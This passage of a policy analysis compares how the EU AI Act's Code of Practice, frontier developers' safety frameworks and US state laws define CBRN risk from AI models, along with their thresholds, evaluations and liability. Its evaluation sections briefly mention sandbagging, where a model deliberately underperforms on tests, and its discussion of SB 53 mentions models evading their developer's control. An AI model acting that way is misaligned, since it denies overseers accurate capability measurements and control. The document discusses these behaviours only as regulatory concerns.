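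A broad interpretation could also burden academic developers, because providers of every general-purpose model have some paperwork to complete, even if the model poses no serious risk. The Commission seems sensitive to this concern. It raised the computing threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 after finding that several of its reference models below the higher figure came from academic groups or research non-profits. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful biology models would face the strictest duties.

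The Act's treatment of research reduces the burden further. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Hopkins describes an exemption for models developed solely for scientific research. Placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a university that shares a model without one would probably have no duties as a provider. This protects academic work but leaves a safety gap, because an attacker can download a university's model as easily as a company's.

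Hopkins argues that the research exemptions do not cover the largest version of ESM3 because it is a commercial product. If the Commission treated the model as general-purpose, its provider might still have until August 2027 to comply, under the transition period for older models.

### Whether the Commission has revised its position

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience or technological developments make it necessary, and it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. On 1 May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. The Commission's FAQ gave the same criterion in late April. Parliament and Council also did not adopt the paper's proposed change to Article 51 when they amended the Act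 in July 2026.

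## August 2025 to 2026: how developers turn the definition into thresholds and tests

Once a general-purpose model falls under Article 55, its provider has to decide how much CBRN risk is acceptable. The Code sets out steps for making and justifying that decision, but providers set the thresholds themselves.

### Who signed the Code and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Companies can join or withdraw at any time. Accexible, for example, was listed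 in April 2026 but not in September.

Many of the 21 signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. The Safety and Security Chapter is relevant only to providers of such models, although other companies may choose to apply it. Signing the Code therefore does not show that a company assesses CBRN risk.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, a decision it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For CBRN risk it has made the same commitments as Anthropic or OpenAI.

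Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, it claimed that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to Soares, Meta still had not signed a year later.

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has to report and justify its own measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For Signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

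The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. If Meta did not set measurable CBRN thresholds, for instance, it would have to explain what it did instead and why that was enough.

The Commission also said that Signatories would not necessarily break the Code if they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. The AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith.

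### Scenarios and background information

A Signatory carries out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. During development, it also runs quicker, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation. The Code treats CBRN risk as already identified, so CBRN-specific work begins with Measure 2.2, which requires the Signatory to describe scenarios in which the risk might materialise.

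The evaluation organisation METR wrote a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the Code's third draft. The template has two CBRN scenarios. In one, a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology uses the model to develop a dangerous pathogen. In the other, someone with little background in chemistry produces a chemical weapon.

Both scenarios concern barriers to entry. A Signatory that copied only these would have no scenario for a specialist who causes more harm with the model's help, or for a laboratory accident, although the Code's definition covers both cases. The gap would affect the rest of the assessment, because the risk modelling builds on the scenarios.

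Measure 3.1 requires information that does not depend on the particular model. The suggested methods include searches, literature reviews, expert interviews, forecasts, incident databases and reviews of the training data. Incident records are less useful for CBRN risk than for a common harm such as fraud, because there have been so few CBRN attacks. A Signatory therefore has to rely more on experts, whose judgements are harder to check.

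### What the evaluations measure

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Of the methods the Code lists, sets of questions with known answers take the fewest resources. They test whether a model answers correctly, but not whether a person could use those answers in a laboratory. METR's template includes a similar warning that scores on its suggested benchmarks do not clearly correspond to a capacity for real-world harm.

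A human uplift study comes closer to measuring the risk the Code defines. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that can use the model or a group that cannot, give both groups the same harmless task and compare the results.

The Code's list also includes proxy evaluations for classified materials. These are especially relevant to nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of the knowledge secret and a company cannot simply write exam questions about it. The company can instead test its model on unclassified problems that require similar skills. A low score is reassuring only if those problems resemble the classified ones, and the company may be unable to check this without a government's help.

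Appendix 3 requires the results of these evaluations to be accurate within the test, reproducible, and a reasonable guide to what would happen outside it. The Signatory must also make enough effort to draw out the model's capabilities, a process the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, its testers must be as skilled at this as the attackers in its scenarios. For example, if attackers could retrain a model to stop refusing requests, a test that counted every refusal as a lack of knowledge would understate the risk.

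Testers must have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

### Independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified external evaluators, because a company that tests its own model has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security, and they must be financially and operationally independent of the Signatory.

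The two exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, and for a Signatory that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. Such a search could well fail for CBRN risk, since few organisations combine weapons expertise with skill in testing AI. The Signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

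After a model's release, Measure 3.5 has a Signatory give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with minimal safeguards. The Signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That exception will probably matter more for CBRN findings than for most others, because a detailed account of what a model revealed could help an attacker.

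### Estimating probability and severity

Measure 3.3 requires the Signatory to map the pathways through which its model could lead to harm. The Signatory then estimates the probability and severity of that harm under Measure 3.4. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate".

A single word can be better than a precise figure, which would often be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year seriously attempt an attack and that each has between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then between 0.002 and 0.2 a year. A model that doubles each person's chance would add the same amount again, which is between one attack every 500 years and one every five years.

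An uplift study can help estimate the doubling, but it cannot narrow the hundredfold range in the starting figure. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach very different but defensible estimates of the risk.

### Tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a Signatory to define systemic risk tiers for deciding whether CBRN risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though a Signatory can add other measures such as risk estimates. There must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Because CBRN risk is on the Code's compulsory list, a Signatory cannot use other criteria instead of tiers, as it may for risks outside the list when tiers are unsuitable.

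The requirement for an unreached tier ensures that a company always has a threshold to measure its next model against. The Framework must also describe in general terms the safeguards that each tier calls for, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

The Signatory applies the tiers with a safety margin to account for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company places a tier at a score of 50 on a test. If the test could understate the model's ability by 10 points, and new tools could add another 5 after release, the company should treat the tier as reached at 35. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

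### The decision to proceed and the Model Report

A Signatory can still release a model that reaches a tier, but Measure 4.2 requires it to determine first that the risks are acceptable. Good safeguards can make them acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the Signatory must take appropriate measures before proceeding, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

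Commitment 7 requires the Signatory to justify its decision in detail in the Model Report, including the safety margin, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Signatory must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's capabilities. This comparison is particularly useful for CBRN risk because it shows how much the assessed risk depends on filters and refusals that a determined user might get around.

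The AI Office also receives all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let it check whether a test was realistic instead of relying only on the score. Developers may redact the report only under national security laws. A US company could therefore have to withhold results on nuclear weapons from the EU regulator, even if it had based its release decision on them.

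A Signatory gives the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. The Signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies the main justification without delay. The Signatory must update the report if something materially undermines the justification and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

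### The shortcut for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 reduces this work for a model that poses no materially greater risk than an earlier "safe reference model". Besides meeting the conditions on scenarios and benchmark scores, the Signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. A Signatory is presumed to know enough about its own models. For a competitor's model, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

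A Signatory whose model qualifies on CBRN risk also does not have to give evaluators free access for that risk after release. This exemption applies to each risk separately, so the same model may still need external tests of its cyber capabilities.

The shortcut suits a cheaper or faster version of an existing model, which may have different uses but no new scientific ability. However, an error in the first assessment can carry over to every later model that relies on it. If the reference model loses its status, the Signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, and the later models can stay on the market in the meantime.

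### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had capability thresholds before the Code existed. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as biological knowledge that could help create weapons. The Code's tiers work in much the same way.

Anthropic now has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The notes in *CB Threat Models* give the wording of CB-1. In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises the change.

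OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The table uses the thresholds from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework and, for Google DeepMind, the CBRN level from September 2025.

| Threshold | Actor | Assistance | Harm | Baseline |
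|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, known chemical or biological weapons | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Expert teams | Replaces world-leading specialists in developing a novel chemical or biological weapon from start to finish | A novel weapon | None given, but the model must match leading specialists |
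| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | A known threat, with no casualty figure | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production process through connected equipment | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated one made without human help | None given |
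| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | The harm expected without the model (implied) |

Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains in April 2026. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but the model has not yet reached a critical level. An earlier trigger fits the Code well because the Code's definition requires a significant change, not a catastrophic one.

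OpenAI's High threshold uses a 2021 baseline, which predates the first widely used chatbots, so it includes all the help that language models have added since then. In this respect it can be stricter than the Act, whose baseline of less advanced models rises with each generation.

### How far the thresholds match the Code

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold correspond closely to the Code's clause on lower barriers to entry. Both thresholds concern people who have some technical education but could not make a weapon alone. Neither explicitly covers complete beginners, but a model that could help one would almost certainly also help someone with a science degree.

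The thresholds match the Code's clause on increased impact less closely. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold concern novel weapons, whereas the Code covers any significant increase in potential impact. A specialist who used a model to make a known weapon far more harmful would fall outside both CB-1, which concerns people with a basic background, and CB-2. Google DeepMind's level refers to additional harm, so it fits the clause better, but it leaves out actors with large resources, such as states.

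The revision of CB-2 may have widened this gap. The threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but it now requires a model that could stand in for the world's leading specialists throughout the work. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, and Anthropic (2026) says in its change log that the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. Read literally, though, the new test seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help an expert team without being able to replace the world's best specialist.

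None of the five thresholds mentions accidents, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover only chemical and biological weapons. METR's template explicitly excludes radiological weapons from its CBRN tier because METR expects them to cause few deaths. That expectation is plausible, but the Code lists radiological risk without setting a minimum death toll, and contamination can do lasting damage without killing many people.

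These gaps do not prove that the companies have breached the Code, because a Signatory can examine accidents or radiological risk in its scenarios and conclude that the risk is low. But Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for CBRN risk, and a model could become more helpful for building nuclear weapons without reaching a tier defined only by biological and chemical ones.

OpenAI's newer framework may add a different kind of limit, based on the scale of harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk by scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The EU definition sets no such minimums, so OpenAI could not use them to disregard a smaller attack that still had a significant impact on the Union market.

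### A model between two thresholds

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper presenting a biological risk benchmark, reports evidence that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. The model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. OpenAI continued to classify GPT-5.5 as High in the biological and chemical domain.

In the Code's terms, the evidence on Opus 4.8 concerns lower barriers for malicious actors. Anthropic would therefore have to justify the release by arguing that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, not that the model gave such people no meaningful help. The CB-2 result meets the requirement for a tier that the model has not reached, but it does not show that the model leaves an attack's potential impact unchanged.

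Because the wording is "could plausibly", Anthropic did not have to prove that the model had helped anyone before introducing stricter safeguards. *CB Threat Models* records a similar judgement, that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1. Treating a threshold as crossed when the evidence is uncertain is one way to apply the Code's safety margin.

The same notes report that Mythos Preview can save even experts substantial time. The Code's clause on barriers can cover such help, but neither of Anthropic's thresholds measures it directly. CB-1 concerns people with basic backgrounds, and CB-2 requires far more than time savings.

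### What a randomised trial can show

A large human uplift study shows how difficult it is to measure whether a model "significantly" lowers a barrier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

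The two groups were roughly equal in size, so these percentages correspond to four people in the model group and five in the other. One more success in the model group would have made the results almost identical. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is consistent with models greatly reducing the completion rate, nearly tripling it, or having no effect.

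The researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on individual tasks by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data do not rule out a small disadvantage.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 1.4-fold uplift on each of three independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4), which is just inside the interval for the whole sequence. Too few people in the trial finished the sequence to show whether small advantages accumulate.

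A larger trial would help, but it could need more than 20 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. If a model raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, a factor of 1.4, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance.

The Code's definition uses "significant" to describe how far a barrier falls or how much the potential impact rises. Anyone applying the Code could confuse this with the statistical meaning, in which a result is "significant" if chance alone would rarely produce a difference at least as large. A company could truthfully report "no significant difference" in a small trial of a model that substantially lowered a barrier. It should report the confidence interval as well as the best estimate, and explain why an effect at the upper end of the interval would be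 acceptable.

The trial is still good evidence against the strongest claims about models from mid-2025. Most novices with access to them did not complete the work, even though such models perform well on written biology tests. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice mistakes, which good written answers only partly provide.

The study is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. It also doesn't measure how much models help trained scientists, or a group with more time and several attempts. Because it compares models with the internet, it doesn't show how much more help newer models give than older ones.

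Trials of this kind are also slow. The results appeared in February 2026, more than six months after the tested models were released. Waiting for such a trial before every release would considerably delay a company's products, and the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example for an evaluation are too few to run one. Developers will therefore continue to rely mainly on written tests and expert judgement. Occasional trials can show how well those methods predict what people achieve in a laboratory.

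### Results that regulators cannot compare

Each developer's choice of scenario, test and baseline may be defensible, but together these choices make it hard to say which model poses more risk. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* on 19 October 2026. The paper's first criticism is that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

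The Code permits much of this variety, including in how companies express their risk estimates. One company measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and another against the internet of 2025. The AI Office can ask for more detail, but it cannot convert one measure into the other.

GovAI also criticises evaluations for covering trusted-access programmes less consistently than standard public releases. Some developers run these programmes to give vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions. Such a version can help a vaccine laboratory whose ordinary questions a filter would block, but it also gives more help to anyone who gets through the vetting dishonestly. The Code already requires the Model Report to describe how versions differ in their safeguards and risks.

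Its remaining criticism is that outsiders can see little of how companies monitor biological risk and respond to new findings, both before and after release. The report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes.
- Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release.
- Report how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand misuse.
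- Link each capability threshold to named responses.
- Report biological uplift in a standard format.

The standard format would probably do the most to make the Code's definition usable. If every provider reported who took part in a study, what the comparison group could use, how many people succeeded and how uncertain the result was, the AI Office could judge significance on similar evidence without prescribing a single threshold.

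However, developers may train their models to do well on a standardised safety test without making them safer in other situations, and a test can lose its value once most models pass it. A common format for reporting results is therefore easier to defend than a single compulsory test, and it would leave companies free to develop better methods.

The priority on named responses addresses another weakness, which is that the Code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier. A company could promise "enhanced monitoring" without committing to anything specific. If it named a response, such as restricting a capability to vetted users, the AI Office could check whether it had done what it promised.

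An earlier paper, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as a model's capabilities grow. It recommends that companies report performance on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, and how often their filters wrongly block harmless questions. Otherwise, a company could get an excellent safety score by refusing to discuss biology at all. *BioTIER* raises the same concern and proposes grading questions by risk and giving verified researchers different access.

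GovAI acknowledges that some of the October recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Companies could adopt others immediately, but one that published unusually detailed results might look riskier than a competitor that published little. That is a good reason for the AI Office to set the format for published results for all companies.

### The Commission's own evaluations

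The AI Office has also begun to acquire tests that do not depend on developers. SecureBio (2026), which builds biological evaluations, announced on 3 February that it was part of a consortium that had won a Commission contract to monitor how AI might expand access to CBRN threats. FAR.AI leads the consortium, which also includes SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. GovAI therefore has a professional interest in how the Commission evaluates models, though this does not weaken its criticisms.

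Over three years, SecureBio will integrate existing evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment framework and develop new ones for threats that current tests miss. It will also build infrastructure to run the evaluations consistently across models, and measure how well human experts do on the same evaluations. If the AI Office ran the same tests under the same conditions on every leading model, it could compare the results directly, whatever thresholds the developers had chosen.

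The expert results will help interpret the scores, but measuring uplift would require studies of people working with the model, such as the one by Hong and colleagues. SecureBio's part of the contract covers only biology, so the AI Office will need other tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risk.

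## 2024 to 2026: how US state laws define the risk by causation

The Code lets each developer decide how much extra help to attackers, or how much extra harm, is too much. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois decided part of this themselves, with definitions that set a threshold number of victims and require a causal link between the model and the harm.

Five texts take this approach, but only three are current law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025 and rewrote it in 2026.

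| Text | Status | Causal term | Harm involving a CBRN weapon | Level of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | "caused or materially enabled" | "mass casualties", with no number | Not specified |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Replaced in March 2026 | "caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Not specified |
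| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | "materially contribute" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "expert-level assistance" |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

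The three current laws define the risk in almost the same words. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators then won a few stricter provisions. None of those provisions changed the definition of the risk.

### The vetoed bill and the first RAISE Act

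SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with a veto on 29 September.

The bill defined "critical harm" as any of several harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, including the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". Cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with limited human supervision could have qualified without mass casualties if they caused $500 million in damage, but the CBRN clause had no such alternative. A radiological attack that closed a business district for years but injured few people could have counted only under a catch-all for harms of comparable severity.

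"Caused" fits a model that acts by itself, but in a CBRN attack a person normally releases the weapon, so the important words are "materially enabled", which the bill did not define. In ordinary usage, "materially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's list of supplies.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have banned the release of such a model. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that critical harms resulting from a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. The current laws contain no equivalent, although a dispute about a model's role in an attack would depend on evidence for such attribution.

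The RAISE Act of June 2025 also used the words "caused or materially enabled" but replaced "mass casualties" with a number. The text published by the New York State Senate defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon or through certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Like SB 1047, the act banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

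That version also had a rule on intervening human actors, which would have mattered greatly for CBRN risk. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, harm inflicted by such an actor "shall not be deemed to result from a developer's activities" unless certain conditions were met, including that those activities were a substantial factor in the harm. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

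A court could reach different results under the "probable consequence" condition depending on whether it considered one user or all of them. In the earlier example of a million users who each have a tiny chance of succeeding, an attack by any particular user is extremely improbable, but an attack by at least one of them is more likely than not. A developer would have relied on the first probability and the state's lawyers on the second.

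The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed this version, including the ban and the rule on intervening actors. LegiPlex (2026), a legislative tracker, dates the replacement to 27 March 2026. The new text provides only that nothing in the law prevents a large developer from asserting that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. It does not specify when that argument succeeds. SB 53 and SB 315 contain no rule on intervening human actors.

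### What SB 53 defines

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto of SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the United States and SB 1047 as its stricter predecessor.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" harm above the figures in the table. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

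The earlier texts define a *harm*, but SB 53 defines a catastrophic *risk*, which can exist before anyone has died. The developer has to predict what its model might contribute to, so it forecasts the causal link and doesn't have to prove it from a past attack.

Under the statute, expert-level assistance with a weapon poses a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the damage. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the assistance and the casualty figure as if either were enough, and gives the figure as 50 or more people. On that reading, expert help with a weapon that could injure only five people would pose a catastrophic risk.

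The figure applies to the size of one incident, not to the expected harm. Suppose a model adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that seriously injures 20,000 people. The expected number of additional victims is 20 a year, and the risk is catastrophic if a one-in-1,000 chance is "material". If the model were instead certain to contribute to one attack a year with 40 victims, the expected number would be twice as high, but the risk would fall outside the definition.

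This matters less for contagious diseases, which can easily exceed the casualty figure, than for other attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. An attack on that scale would not reach the casualty figure, though the damage from contaminated buildings might come close to the property figure.

OpenAI reportedly uses almost the same figures in its May 2026 framework, which it wrote partly for the Code, although the Code has none.

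### Material contribution

None of the three current laws defines "materially contribute". The phrase appeared earlier in SB 1047, in an exception for models combined with other software, and SB 53 made it central to the definition.

In ordinary English, "contribute" describes a looser link than "materially enabled". A model enables a weapon if it helps make the weapon possible, but it can contribute to deaths even if fewer people would have died without it. Suppose a trained specialist who could already have produced a weapon capable of harming 100 people uses a model's help to produce one that harms 1,000. The developer could dispute that the model enabled the weapon, but could hardly dispute that it contributed to the deaths. SB 53 can therefore cover the same kind of case as the Code's clause on increased impact, if the model's help was expert-level.

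A court might not draw such a fine distinction, and no reported decision has addressed the point. But SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the wider reading.

The contribution also has to come from the developer's own activities, such as deploying the model. This is easy to show if an attacker used the company's chatbot, but harder if someone stole the model and retrained it to answer dangerous questions. However, the listed activities include "storage", so a developer that stored the model carelessly could still have contributed.

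### Expert-level assistance

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did not specify how good a model's help had to be. The current laws require "expert-level assistance" but do not explain the phrase. It most naturally describes the help rather than the person receiving it, so it would cover a model that gives a beginner the kind of advice an experienced weapons scientist could give.

The Code sets no such level; its test is how far the model lowers a barrier. The two tests can produce different results. A model that never exceeds the knowledge of a good undergraduate, but explains every elementary step and every mistake to a beginner for months, might lower the beginner's barriers a great deal without giving one answer that needed an expert. A prosecutor could argue that months of accurate, tailored guidance together amount to an expert's help. That argument has some force, since few beginners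 could find a human tutor for such a project.

SB 53 also requires that the assistance concern the "creation or release" of a weapon. The Code also lists acquisition and distribution, and it covers materials that are not yet part of a weapon. A model that helped someone buy or steal a finished weapon would fall under the Code, but under SB 53 its developer could argue that the model had not helped anyone create or release anything. Most accidents also fall outside SB 53's definition, because a lawful laboratory that lets a dangerous material escape is not usually working on a weapon.

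The state definitions also exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, whereas the Code treats public availability only as evidence of how much a model adds. SB 1047's exception was narrower in that it applied only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information. As the forum post *My takes on SB 1047* points out, a developer could therefore have been liable for repeating public but specialised material.

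Under SB 53's exception, the other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot qualify by showing that older AI models already give the same information. The state laws therefore continue to compare a model with what people can find without AI, while the Act's baseline rises as less advanced models improve.

### Whether these laws set a liability standard

The Future of Privacy Forum called the rule in the first RAISE Act a "narrower liability standard" than SB 53's. Courts normally use a liability standard to decide when one party must pay another for harm, but the current laws do not set one.

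Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates) can incur a civil penalty for five things:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document,
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework,
- failing to report a critical safety incident,
- publishing or transmitting a document that does not comply with the law,
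- breaking its own published framework.

SB 53 does not list contributing to deaths as a violation. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the money does not compensate victims. A developer that published everything required, kept its promises and reported an attack on time would owe nothing under SB 53, however many people died. A missing report could lead to a $1 million penalty even if the model never hurt anyone.

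These penalties mostly enforce duties to plan and disclose. A large developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The risks these documents must address are defined by causation.

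The law has more force than a pure disclosure rule because companies must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises to restrict a model that passes a biological threshold and then releases it without restrictions, the Attorney General can sue without waiting for an attack. But the company sets the threshold, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

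The amended RAISE Act follows the same plan, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It adds an office with rulemaking power within New York's Department of Financial Services, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the office's costs. The act expressly creates no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue for a breach of the statute itself.

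Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish frameworks from 1 January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, can see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have introduced annual audits in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*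 analysis.

Illinois' statute sets the same penalties as New York's and likewise gives victims no right to sue for a violation. Auditors in Illinois check compliance with duties about plans and reports, but they do not certify that a model is safe.

SB 1047 was closer to a true liability law. The Attorney General could have sought monetary and punitive damages, and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. The penalty would have applied to violations that caused death, injury or certain other losses, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

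Even then, the developer would have paid for a violation, not simply for the harm. It could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, and the quality of its safety protocol would have been one of the relevant factors. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi hoped that much of the pressure on companies would come earlier, because outsiders could examine their protocols and replicate their safety tests.

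The label partly fits the first RAISE Act. Its rule on intervening actors would have determined when harm counted against a developer, but the consequences would have been court orders and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). "Disclosure law with a causal definition" more accurately describes the laws that have now been enacted.

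### Who would pay for an attack

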